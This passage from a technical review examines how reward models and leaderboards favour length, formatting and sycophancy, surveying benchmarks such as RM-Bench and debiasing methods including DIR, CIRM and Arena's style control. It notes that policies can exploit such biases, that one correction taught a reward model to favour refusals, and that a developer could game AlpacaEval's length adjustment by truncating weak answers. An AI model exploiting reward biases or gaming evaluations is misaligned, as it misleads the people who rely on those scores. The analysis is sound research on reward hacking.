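A reward model that responded only to correctness would do equally well on all three splits. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall score in 2024, chose the correct answer in 89.0 per cent of easy comparisons, 74.7 per cent of normal ones and 46.6 per cent of hard ones. Its accuracy on the hard split was only 28.4 per cent in mathematics and 30.7 per cent in programming, so in those subjects it usually scored a wrong answer in a richer style above a plainer correct one. By contrast, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5 per cent on the easy split and 69.4 per cent on the hard one, which suggests that it favoured plainer answers.

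The average over the splits can hide such preferences. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) debiased a reward model, and its hard score rose by 14.2 points while its easy score fell by 14.0. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) tested a new design that raised one model's overall score from 58.0 to 59.8, although its hard score fell from 34.7 to 21.1.

Some developers train a reward model to score qualities such as correctness and verbosity separately, which seems like a direct way to keep them apart. Liu and colleagues examined one such model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Its correctness score clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones only on the safety prompts. In mathematics and programming, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. The overlap shows that the model often missed errors, but not that verbosity was the reason.

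### Whether the detailed version has the same content

RM-Bench classes the difference between its "concise" and "detailed" answers as one of style. But Liu and colleagues produced the concise versions by having GPT-4o summarise the detailed ones, which leaves out some of the content. On general knowledge, the correct answers average 40 tokens when concise and 351 when detailed. For example, the concise answer about Schrödinger's cat is a single sentence, while the detailed one adds who devised the thought experiment and when, and explains that it is not a real experiment.

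Even removing the Markdown seems to have changed the content. The instruction was to remove only the formatting, but the formatted answer about the cat describes the sealed box, the Geiger counter and the poison, and the plain one does not. Correct answers to the safety prompts average 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 without it, and headings and asterisks could hardly account for the 213-token difference. In programming, the average drops only from 664 to 628, about what one would expect from removing formatting alone.

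The extra content sometimes makes a wrong answer worse. One programming task is to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The concise wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds halves differently. The detailed wrong answer uses the same code but adds the false statement that the function does what the task requires, so a careful judge has more reason to reject it.

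How much this weakens the test depends on the subject. A long solution to an equation is still wrong if its result is wrong, so a score of 28.4 per cent in mathematics is a real failure whatever the extra tokens contain. The case is less clear for general knowledge, where some readers might learn more from a full account of the cat experiment with one wrong term than from a single correct sentence. A reward model that scores the full account higher gives the detail more weight than the error, but the detail is partly substance. The normal split mostly avoids this difficulty because the two answers in each comparison have the same style and about the same length.

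### Comparing reward models with human readers

A test with restyled answers can show that a reward model's score changes with the wording, but not that the score should stay the same. RM-Bench avoids this problem by making one of the answers wrong. If both answers are acceptable, the tester needs some other standard for judging the scores.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured four reward models against human judgment. For each of their five features (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), they took 100 questions and used RATE's double rewriting to make a pair of answers to each, one with more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair, and the team counted how often the reward models disagreed with the majority.

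The models and people disagreed on 39.4 per cent of pairs on average. Disagreement was over 50 per cent for vagueness and jargon, and lowest for structure, at around 15 per cent. The models chose the longer answer 60.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent for people. For sycophancy, the models and people chose the more agreeable answer about equally often but still disagreed on about 40 per cent of pairs, so equal rates are weak evidence of agreement.

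The human majority is an unreliable standard for some features. The team reports an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a split vote as two thirds. For length, this rate was 71.9 per cent, which implies that the three judges were unanimous on only about 16 per cent of the pairs. On the rest, a different third judge could easily have reversed the result, so even an excellent reward model would often have disagreed with the majority. For vagueness, the reported rate implies that the judges were unanimous on about 57 per cent of the pairs. The researchers judged those pairs themselves because the questions were about research on language processing.

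Disagreement about vagueness, too, is more about substance than style. GPT-4o wrote the vague version under a prompt to touch on a wider range of aspects without giving enough detail, and the other version under a prompt to go deeper into the most relevant one, so the two answers make different claims. When people preferred the specific answer and the reward models scored the vague one higher, the models gave substance too little weight.

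The low figure for structure also calls for caution, because the published prompt for removing structure is identical to the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the team did use that prompt, some of the "unstructured" answers may have kept their lists.

To reduce the disagreement, the team retrained the reward models on counterfactual data. They took preference pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and left the preference label unchanged. With 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The table gives the change for each feature in percentage points.

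| Feature | Change in disagreement with people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. The small increases for sycophancy and structure plausibly arose because the answer with the added feature always loses in the new pairs, so training lowers its score whether or not the model had overvalued the feature before. The original models chose structured answers about as often as people did, but the retrained models chose them less often than people did.

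That result makes sense because Bharadwaj's target is the human rate, whereas Zhang's is indifference to structure. A model that ignored length and chose the longer answer in 50 per cent of these pairs would meet Zhang's standard but still choose long answers more often than the people in the experiment did.

### Styles that particular users prefer

Matching the majority's preferences still leaves out readers who disagree. Making an answer longer and warmer, for example, can improve it for one user and make it worse for another who wants it brief and formal. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether reward models can take account of such differences. It combined 18 sets of values, drawn from real responses to the World Values Survey, with 16 combinations of preferences about verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth to create 288 imaginary users. GPT-4o wrote pairs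 of answers to questions such as whether family is important, with one answer in each pair closer to a user's values, and then rewrote them in every style.

In a third of the comparisons, both answers take the same position and only one has the style that the user prefers. A reward model made invariant to style could do no better than chance on these. Style is part of what the score should measure here, so treating it as spurious would be a mistake.

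In other comparisons, one answer matched the user's values in the wrong style, and the other matched the style but not the values. Ghate and colleagues tested four general language models acting as judges and two trained reward models, giving each the user's full profile without saying which part mattered more. On average, the models chose the answer in the preferred style 32.83 percentage points more often than the one with the preferred values. The profiles contained about 200 statements about values and only four about style, so the relevant values might have been hard to find. But the models still favoured style when the team cut the profiles to four of each.

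Ghate and colleagues describe this as a bias towards style over substance. It is evidence that style has a strong influence, but the benchmark doesn't include real people's choices when their style preferences and values conflict. The answer that fits the user's values less well is sometimes just more neutral. A religious user who finds long answers tiring might reasonably prefer a short, neutral reply to a long, devout one. The conversations are also synthetic, and the team kept only those in which GPT-4.1 could identify the right answer from the relevant preferences alone, so the users' values and style preferences are probably clearer than in ordinary conversation.

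Users' preferences can differ on substance as well as style. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 2,830 questions from people whose particular needs were known. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a winning answer that met those needs and a losing one that deliberately avoided them. For example, one user with a problem at work needed advice on talking to a supervisor, and the losing answer dealt only with technical matters. Human raters gave the winning answers at least 4.84 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs, and the losing ones no more than 1.49. General quality differed much less, although the losing answers were somewhat worse there too. The best model reached 75.94 per cent accuracy without information about the user, while a model given the user's needs was right at least 97.8 per cent of the time.

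To test whether the reward models were responding to wording, Ma and colleagues had another language model paraphrase every answer, changing vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the meaning. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Their scores therefore depended mostly on features that paraphrasing preserved, as one would expect if the models scored answers by which needs they addressed. However, a model could have ranked many individual pairs differently without its average accuracy changing.

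The paraphrases also preserve some features of style. Ma and colleagues trained a simple classifier to pick the winning answer from five measurements, including the number of tokens, the average sentence length and the density of punctuation. Without access to the meaning, it was right 62.4 to 64.9 per cent of the time. A rewriter told to vary the words and keep every fact will tend to produce a text of similar length, so a reward model that favoured longer answers could have kept that preference throughout the experiment.

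## Experiments that remove style from the reward

If a reward model favours long answers, an engineer can try to remove that preference. Success would be the best practical argument for separability. If length no longer affects the score and the model still picks the correct answer as often as before, then length and correctness were separable to that extent, even if monists are right about wording in general.

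Researchers must decide which features count as spurious before they can correct the reward for them. Some have chosen the features themselves, and others have relied on the preference labels, a language model or a benchmark. How they choose affects how much a successful correction can prove.

### A separate head for length or format

ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a reward model two heads that share the same internal representation. Yang and colleagues describe them as a quality component and a length component. During training, the sum of the two scores has to predict the preference labels, while a penalty keeps the quality score from correlating with length. If an annotator chose a long answer partly for its explanations and partly for its length, the length head is meant to account for the effect of length. After training, the engineer discards that head and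 uses only the quality score.

Zhang and colleagues, who had measured the effects of bold type and lists, applied the same idea to formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives results for training data with the same kind of planted pairs as Zhang's experiment. An ordinary reward model chose bold versions 89 per cent of the time and lists 92.5 per cent. With the format correction, the rates fell to 50.5 and 53 per cent.

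In both designs, the developers must choose the feature and be able to count it. The penalties also use Pearson's correlation, which detects only straight-line relationships. A reward model that scored answers of about 200 words higher than shorter or longer ones could depend heavily on length and still show no correlation with it.

### Removing information about a named feature

Li and colleagues address this problem with mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, whatever the shape of the relationship. Their method, DIR, aims to maximise

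I(predicted preference; prompt and answers) − λ × I(predicted preference; b)

where I is mutual information, b is the unwanted attribute and λ sets the strength of the correction. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real texts, so the method uses bounds on them. The bound on the first term turns out to be ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

For the second term, a small classifier learns to predict b from the difference between the model's internal representations of the two answers. When the attribute is length, b records only whether the preferred answer was the longer one. The reward model then pays a penalty for each pair:

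penalty = log q(this pair's b) − average of log q(b) over the b values in the batch

Here q is the probability that the classifier assigns from this pair's representation. If the preferred answer is longer in half of the batch, the penalty is about 1.1 when the classifier gives the right label a probability of 90 per cent, and zero when it gives 50 per cent. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier does worse. As with the adversaries in style transfer, a classifier's failure does not prove that the information has been removed.

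DIR works well on planted cues. On the formatting data, it brought the two rates to 51.2 and 52 per cent. On a filtered version of RewardBench, a general test of reward models, it was 6.5 to 8.7 points more accurate than the ordinary model in three of the four categories and 5.3 points less accurate in the fourth. The case for separating style from substance is strongest here, because bold type added to an otherwise identical answer is an irrelevant feature in Joshi's sense.

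Length was harder to remove. On RM-Bench, the correlation between length and score was 0.533 for the ordinary reward model and 0.468 for DIR, the lowest of the methods compared. Li and colleagues treat the correlation as bias, noting that the preferred answers in their training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones. But RM-Bench's longer answers also contain more information, so part of the remaining correlation may come from the model rewarding substance.

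### Leaving the decision to the labels or to a language model

Yang and colleagues object that developers cannot foresee every feature that a language model might exploit. Their reward model, CausalRM, therefore works without a list. An encoder splits the internal representation of an answer into two codes, one "causal" and one "non-causal", and three further components shape what each code contains:

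- The reward head reads only the causal code and learns to predict the preference labels. A penalty on the amount of information in this code encourages it to keep only what helps.
- A decoder rebuilds the original representation from both codes, so whatever the causal code drops has to go into the other one.
- An adversary learns to predict the preferred answer from the non-causal code. Training changes the encoder in the direction that makes the adversary worse, which drives anything that predicts preferences out of that code.

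In effect, the design treats a feature as spurious if it doesn't predict the preference labels. This is a weakness because spurious features do predict the labels. If annotators voted for long answers because they were long, length helps to predict their votes. Training then encourages the reward head to use length, and the adversary pushes length out of the non-causal code, even though it belongs there. The design is better suited to discarding features unrelated to the votes.

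Yang and colleagues nevertheless report that CausalRM is less sensitive to length and sycophancy than standard models. The information penalty may explain this, since it may outweigh the benefit of keeping a feature that only weakly predicts the votes. The same penalty would apply to a substantive feature that rarely affects the votes, such as a warning about a dangerous drug interaction.

In their work on causal rubrics, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) have a language model list the qualities that should make an answer better, then train the reward model on synthetic answers that vary in those qualities. As Wang and colleagues note, the aim is to avoid naming the spurious features in advance. A rubric can also depend on the prompt, so gentleness could count for a letter of condolence but not for a medical summary. However, the method treats any quality that the language model leaves off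 the list as style.

### Resetting neurons

Shinoda and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. Their method, CIRM, estimates what the scores would be if two answers were equal in length, paragraph breaks, bold markers, exclamation marks and overlap with the prompt. The researchers chose these five features and how to count each.

Using 500 examples, they compute how closely the activity of each neuron follows each feature. They select the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations, less than 2 per cent of the total. Whenever the model scores a new answer, CIRM resets those neurons to their median values, m*, and compares

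r(answer A, m*) − r(answer B, m*)

Causal theorists call this a controlled direct effect, the effect of changing the answer while holding an intermediate variable fixed. Unlike counterfactual rewriting, the method doesn't require anyone to write "the same answer at half the length", because it changes neuron activations inside the model and leaves the text alone. However, a neuron whose activity follows length may also follow the amount of explanation, and resetting it removes information about both.

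The correction moved the scores of the two answers about autumn leaves to −3.1250 for the false one and −3.0625 for the true one, so the true answer now scores higher. The effect on benchmarks was small. The table compares CIRM with two corrections for length alone, all on the same reward model, FsfairX. One subtracts 0.001 points per character. The other, locally weighted regression, estimates how the score varies with length across a pool of answers and subtracts the estimate. The figures are percentages of correct choices on RM-Bench, where the correct answer has the richer style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard ones.

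| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 | 38.6 |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 | 22.8 |
| Regression on length | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 | −20.4 |
| CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 | 39.9 |

### Removal and reversal

The regression raised accuracy on hard pairs by 30 points, which looks like a triumph until one reads the easy column. A simple model of the score helps to interpret the pattern:

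difference in score = difference in correctness + b × difference in style

With a positive b, style helps the model on easy pairs and misleads it on hard ones. If a correction brought b to zero, accuracy would be about the same on all three splits, near 75 per cent for FsfairX. If it reversed the sign of b, the easy and hard figures would swap, giving about 50, 76 and 88 from easy to hard. The regression produced 60, 74 and 80. It overcorrected, going more than halfway from removing the preference for rich answers to fully reversing it, so the model came to prefer plain ones. This barely changed the overall score because the loss on easy pairs and the gain on hard ones nearly cancelled out.

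One likely cause is that the regression pools answers to different prompts. Suppose that, across prompts, each extra 100 words goes with one more point of reward, mostly because users request long answers on topics that the language model handles well, but that between two answers to the same prompt, 100 extra words add only 0.3 points. Subtracting a full point for every 100 extra words then penalizes the longer answer by 0.7 points. Fein and colleagues similarly argue that a correction fitted to pooled answers may not work when a system chooses among answers to one prompt.

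On RewardBench, the same regression raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.7 to 90.1 per cent. Accuracy rose 8 points where the preferred answer was shorter and fell 1.7 points where it was longer. RM-Bench compares versions of very different lengths, so an excessive penalty does more damage there.

CIRM did not reverse anything in FsfairX, but it also removed almost nothing, because the tuning procedure had selected only about 1,900 of the model's 2.2 million neurons. In a second reward model, it selected about 21,000 of 1.2 million neurons. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 45.7 to 47.6 per cent, while accuracy on easy pairs fell by half a percentage point. A correction this small could avoid a trade-off even if style and substance were not separate.

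### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues look for a bias in the list of numbers that the reward head reads, which one can picture as a point in space. They choose the bias and write contrasting answers, such as concise and verbose solutions to the same mathematics problems. Subtracting the average point of the concise solutions from that of the verbose ones, then scaling the result to length 1, gives a direction p called a difference-of-means probe. The correction removes the part of a representation h that lies along p:

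h_new = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, the formula removes that part completely.

An invented example, in which two numbers represent each solution, shows both the benefit and the drawback. Suppose the verbose solutions average (7, 5) and the concise ones average (4, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so p = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the reward head returns the first number as the score.

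| Answer | h | Score before | h_new | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with an error | (5, 5) | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 |
| Same error, padded | (8, 9) | 8 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 |
| Error corrected, not padded | (7, 5) | 7 | (2.08, −1.56) | 2.08 |

Before the projection, the padded wrong answer scores higher than the corrected one. Afterwards, padding has no effect on the score, and the corrected answer scores highest. But its lead over the original shrinks from 2 to 1.28, because correcting the error moved the answer partly along p. If correctness and padding had pointed in exactly the same direction, the projection would have removed both.

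When Fein and colleagues applied several probes together to five real reward models, the models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer general benchmark, fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The largest loss in any one model was 1.9 points. The team concludes that the corrections do no significant harm, but their statistical test rules out only a loss of five points or more, which they say is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

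The team divides biases into two classes according to how well a projection reduces them. Length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list are "low-complexity" biases, which the projection reduces, while sycophancy and sensitivity to particular models' styles are "high-complexity" biases, which are harder to reduce. For sycophancy, the projection could not reduce agreement with users' mistakes without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm.

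To measure sensitivity to model styles, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each answer was under ten language models. For each model m, they used

relative typicality = log-probability per byte under m − median of the same quantity under the other models

and correlated the result with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. This is style in Goodman's sense of a signature. The correlations don't show that the signature itself earned the reward, since answers typical of a better language model may also be better answers. The researchers themselves describe the signal as entangled with content, and argue that a simple global correction cannot work for it.

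Their division describes how a reward model encodes a feature, which helps a developer decide what to repair first but does not settle whether the reward should ignore that feature. Uncertainty falls in the easily corrected class, but "may" is often part of what an answer asserts, so a linear correction can remove substance as easily as style.

Fein and colleagues also suggest why the second class is hard to correct. Spurious features correlate with quality and with one another, so correcting along one direction may shift a bias to another feature, as in the earlier example of contractions and "you".

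### Corrections that adapt to the data

Two methods from September 2026 make the correction depend on the dataset. BiasReducer, by Liu and colleagues, begins with seven attributes chosen by the researchers: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Training on measured differences between answers, and on controlled rewrites for most attributes, gives each attribute its own internal signal. The method then finds the direction C in which the model's representation varies with that signal, and edits the weights w of the reward head:

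w_new = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

For each attribute, the program chooses the λ that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by no more than two points. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores, then applies up to four edits. It doesn't use people's preferences from the new dataset, so it can't test whether the attributes it selects should influence the scores.

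Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5 to 60.8 per cent on RM-Bench's hard pairs and from 67.0 to 73.9 per cent on a benchmark of superficial biases. The largest gain, from 32.8 to 50.8 per cent, was on Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu and colleagues built from 1,000 human votes. In every pair, the answer people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred and had at least as much formatting, so a rule that always picked the shorter answer would score 100 per cent.

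Such a test therefore cannot distinguish removal from reversal. At λ = 1, the edited score no longer varies with the attribute's signal in the training data, and above 1 the relationship changes sign. With the Mistral-7B reward model, accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict rose by 7.4 points at λ = 0.5, 21.5 at λ = 1 and 31.4 at the selected strengths. The larger gain at the selected strengths suggests that the edit went beyond removal.

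The other method, patterning, changes the training data. Wang and colleagues sample many slightly different versions of a trained reward model and measure how its losses (a measure of error) vary together. For each training pair and each split of RM-Bench they compute a susceptibility:

susceptibility = −covariance(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

If the versions that do well on a pair also tend to do well on hard comparisons, the pair's susceptibility is negative, and giving it more weight should lower the loss on hard comparisons. The researchers set a target for the losses, calculate weights for all the pairs that should move the losses towards it, and retrain the model. Their main target is worse performance on easy comparisons and better performance on normal and hard ones. Because RM-Bench defines the bias, the researchers don't have to specify length or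 formatting.

Averaged over all subjects, the percentage of correct choices rose on hard pairs about as much as it fell on easy ones. The percentages for individual subjects are more informative.

| Subject | Easy, normal, hard before | Easy, normal, hard after |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90.5, 73.2, 29.9 | 65.5, 74.3, 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 88.7, 60.6, 21.4 | 77.3, 58.4, 35.2 |
| Programming | 73.0, 52.2, 29.1 | 73.2, 52.9, 29.4 |
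| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3, 92.2, 74.9 | 52.2, 75.4, 89.1 |

On general knowledge, the correction had nearly the effect expected from removing style. It eliminated the gap between easy and hard pairs and slightly raised accuracy on normal pairs, where the two answers have the same style. In programming, it did almost nothing. On harmless requests that sound alarming, it reversed the preference and lowered accuracy on normal pairs by 16.8 points.

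Wang and colleagues traced much of this damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. More than a quarter had negative weights, in which case the method swaps the winner and the loser. When the researchers set all 2,112 weights back to 1, the drop on easy pairs of this kind shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain on hard pairs remained. The longer answer in these training pairs usually did what the user had asked, so length was an indicator of substance, and correcting against length also taught the model to favour refusals.

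A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, limited the loss on those easy pairs to 1.7 points. But the improvement on hard pairs was smaller (10.2 points instead of 14.2), and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. When the researchers weighted the data by length alone, accuracy was higher on hard pairs than on easy ones, as it had been with the regression.

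### How much better benchmark scores prove

A developer can reply that none of this matters if the corrected reward produces better answers, and there is some evidence that it does. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B against a reward model corrected by BiasReducer, its answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and their quality, as rated by another language model, rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. A second model trained this way also wrote shorter answers, but its rating barely changed. In Fein's experiments, a system that picked the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems chose a correct one 62.8 per cent of the time after the length correction, up from 62.1. That gain is tiny, but it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of style, because the problems have known answers.

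The results for DIR are also encouraging. In one experiment, Li and colleagues corrected for both length and a planted flattering phrase. Accuracy rose by 7 points on hard pairs and 2.3 on normal ones, and fell by 1.1 on easy ones. If the correction had merely weakened a preference for rich answers, accuracy should have fallen on easy pairs about as much as it rose on hard ones, so the model had probably become better at recognising correct answers. Language models trained with DIR's length-corrected rewards also averaged 66.2 across nine tests of knowledge and skill, against a baseline of 62.8, though about three quarters of that improvement came from a single trivia test.

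These results support the modest claim that a developer can reduce some stylistic preferences without noticeable harm to the kinds of answer tested. They are weaker evidence that the corrections removed only style, because many of the tests share the methods' assumption about what counts as style. RM-Bench counts extra detail as style, so a reward model that learned to prefer one-sentence answers to full explanations would score higher on the hard pairs. The patterning experiment uses RM-Bench both to set the target and to grade the result. The researchers also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so it isn't a fully independent check.

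Benchmark accuracy also doesn't reliably predict how well a reward model will work in training. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters scored best on both benchmarks. A Llama model trained on examples chosen by that reward model won 49.6 per cent of comparisons with a reference model. The figure was 49.7 per cent when the examples were chosen by FsfairX, which is about a tenth of the size, and 51.2 per cent after CIRM was applied to FsfairX. Another language model judged these comparisons, and such judges can also be biased by style.

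A stricter test would include pairs in which the suppressed feature, such as length or hedging, is part of the substance. For example, the longer answer might contain a warning that the shorter one lacks, or the hedged answer might be accurate while the confident one is overstated. RM-Bench's pairs differ mainly in errors and refusals, so a reward model could lose the ability to recognise a missing warning with little change in its RM-Bench score.

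## Human votes and leaderboards adjusted for style

RM-Bench depends on its designers' idea of style. Public votes avoid this drawback because visitors ask their own questions and choose the answer they prefer. But voters also respond to length and formatting, so leaderboard operators have tried to subtract the effect of style from the votes.

### Style terms in Arena's ranking

On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed language models and votes for one. The site began as a research project at UC Berkeley, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. It ranks language models using the Bradley-Terry model, estimating one strength, β, for each language model instead of one score for each answer.

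In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group behind the site, added style to the formula. According to LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the probability that model A beats model B becomes

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z values are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, lists and bold type. Each γ measures how strongly the votes are associated with one of these differences. The regression estimates every β and γ together, choosing the values that best predict the votes.

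Each difference is relative to the total:

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescales the results so the coefficients are comparable.

In an invented example, every style feature is three times as large in model B's response as in model A's, so each relative difference is 0.5. We assume that rescaling turns each 0.5 into 1. The example uses the coefficients LMSYS found.

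| Feature | Model A | Model B | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 200 | 600 | 0.249 |
| List elements | 3 | 9 | 0.031 |
| Headers | 1 | 3 | 0.024 |
| Bold elements | 2 | 6 | 0.019 |

If B wins 55 per cent of the votes, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model puts B's strength 0.20 above A's. In the adjusted model, style gives B an advantage of 0.32 (the sum of the coefficients), so B's strength is 0.12 below A's. The formula predicts that A would win 53 per cent of the votes if the two models wrote in the same style.

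Length accounts for most of this effect. In an otherwise even contest, one extra unit of length raises a response's chance of winning to 56 per cent, while one extra unit of each of the three kinds of formatting raises it to about 52 per cent. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists includes part of the effect of length.

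### What moved in the ranking

The table gives the overall ranks of some well-known models in 2024. Arena allows ties, so several models can share a rank.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

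Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, had ranked level with much larger models but fell behind them after the adjustment for style. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first. But the results depend on which style features LMSYS adjusted for. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th place to 14th when LMSYS adjusted for length, to 8th when it adjusted for formatting, and to 10th when it adjusted for both.

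Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, as its dataset of past leaderboards shows. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. A style coefficient estimated from one kind of request may therefore be wrong for another.

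Arena added two more terms in May 2026, after it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. One term corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, which is plainly spurious. The other corrects for the advantage models had when they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. This advantage is harder to classify, because users may have liked a familiar manner or the new answer may have fitted the conversation better. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found in 2025 that Gemini models did better when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model, which is compatible with either explanation.

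### Equal lengths in AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, had already adjusted a leaderboard that used a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and another copy of GPT-4 Turbo estimated which answer was better. The team asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted

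P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = θ + φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation) + instruction term

Here θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The tanh function flattens out, reaching 0.76 at one standard deviation and never exceeding 1, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. Unlike Arena's coefficients, φ can differ between models. To get the adjusted win rate, the team set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all instructions.

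The correction made the leaderboard much harder to game. Before the correction, the baseline model beat its own ordinary answers 64.3 per cent of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9 per cent of the time when told to be concise. After the correction, the figures were 51.6 and 41.9 per cent. The concise answers still lost more often than they won, perhaps because the formula didn't remove all of the judge's bias or because some of the answers left out things the user needed.

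The adjusted ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its ranking still included people's preference for long answers. Correcting the judge for length brought it closer to those people, which suggests that it had favoured length more than they did. This supports the correction by Bharadwaj's standard, which is to match human choices, but it doesn't show that a judge should be indifferent to length.

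Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a variable through which a model affects the vote. LMSYS calls it a confounder, which normally means an outside cause that distorts the comparison. "Mediator" is more accurate because a language model produces the length of its own answers. Adjusting for length therefore removes part of what the model did, and someone has to judge whether that part deserved credit.

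A developer could game the length adjustment by making a model cut its answers short whenever it was doing badly. The short answers would lose, the regression would attribute the losses to their length, and the adjustment would compensate for them. Dubois and colleagues guarded against this by penalising large values of φ, so that the formula attributes poor results first to the model's weakness and only then to length.

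### What a coefficient for lists can mean

The same ambiguity arises without trickery. Suppose model P always writes lists, model Q never does, and P wins 60 per cent of the votes. P's strength advantage and the list coefficient must add up to 0.405, but any split of that total fits the votes equally well.

| P's advantage in strength | List coefficient | P's predicted win rate if neither used lists |
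|---|---|---|
| 0.405 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.200 | 0.205 | 55% |
| 0 | 0.405 | 50% |

P may be a better model that also uses lists often, or its whole lead may come from the lists. More votes on the same two models wouldn't show which is true.

Arena can estimate a coefficient because most models use lists only some of the time. Suppose that two equally strong models meet 1,000 times with a list in just one of the answers, and the answer with the list wins 600 times. The list coefficient is again 0.405. If lists made no difference, we would expect about 500 wins, so there are 100 extra wins to explain, and at least three explanations are possible:

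- Voters like the look of lists, and the answers are otherwise equally good.
- The answers are instructions, and voters choose the list because its steps are easier to follow.
- The models write lists when they have several good points to make, and the same points would have won in prose.

The regression gives the same coefficient in all three cases and predicts an even split of votes once the layouts match. In the first case, the adjustment removes only the voters' taste for lists. In the second, the prediction is right, but the adjustment removes a real benefit to the reader. In the third, the prediction is wrong, because the response with the better points would still win.

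LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality because of factors the regression leaves out. It gives the example of a reasoning problem, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. The group hoped to run randomised trials. Showing the same answer with bullets to some voters and without them to others would rule out the third explanation, but it would not separate the first two, since in both cases voters prefer the answer because of the list. To separate those, researchers would need to measure another outcome, such as how many mistakes readers make when they follow the instructions.

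### Tone and waiting time

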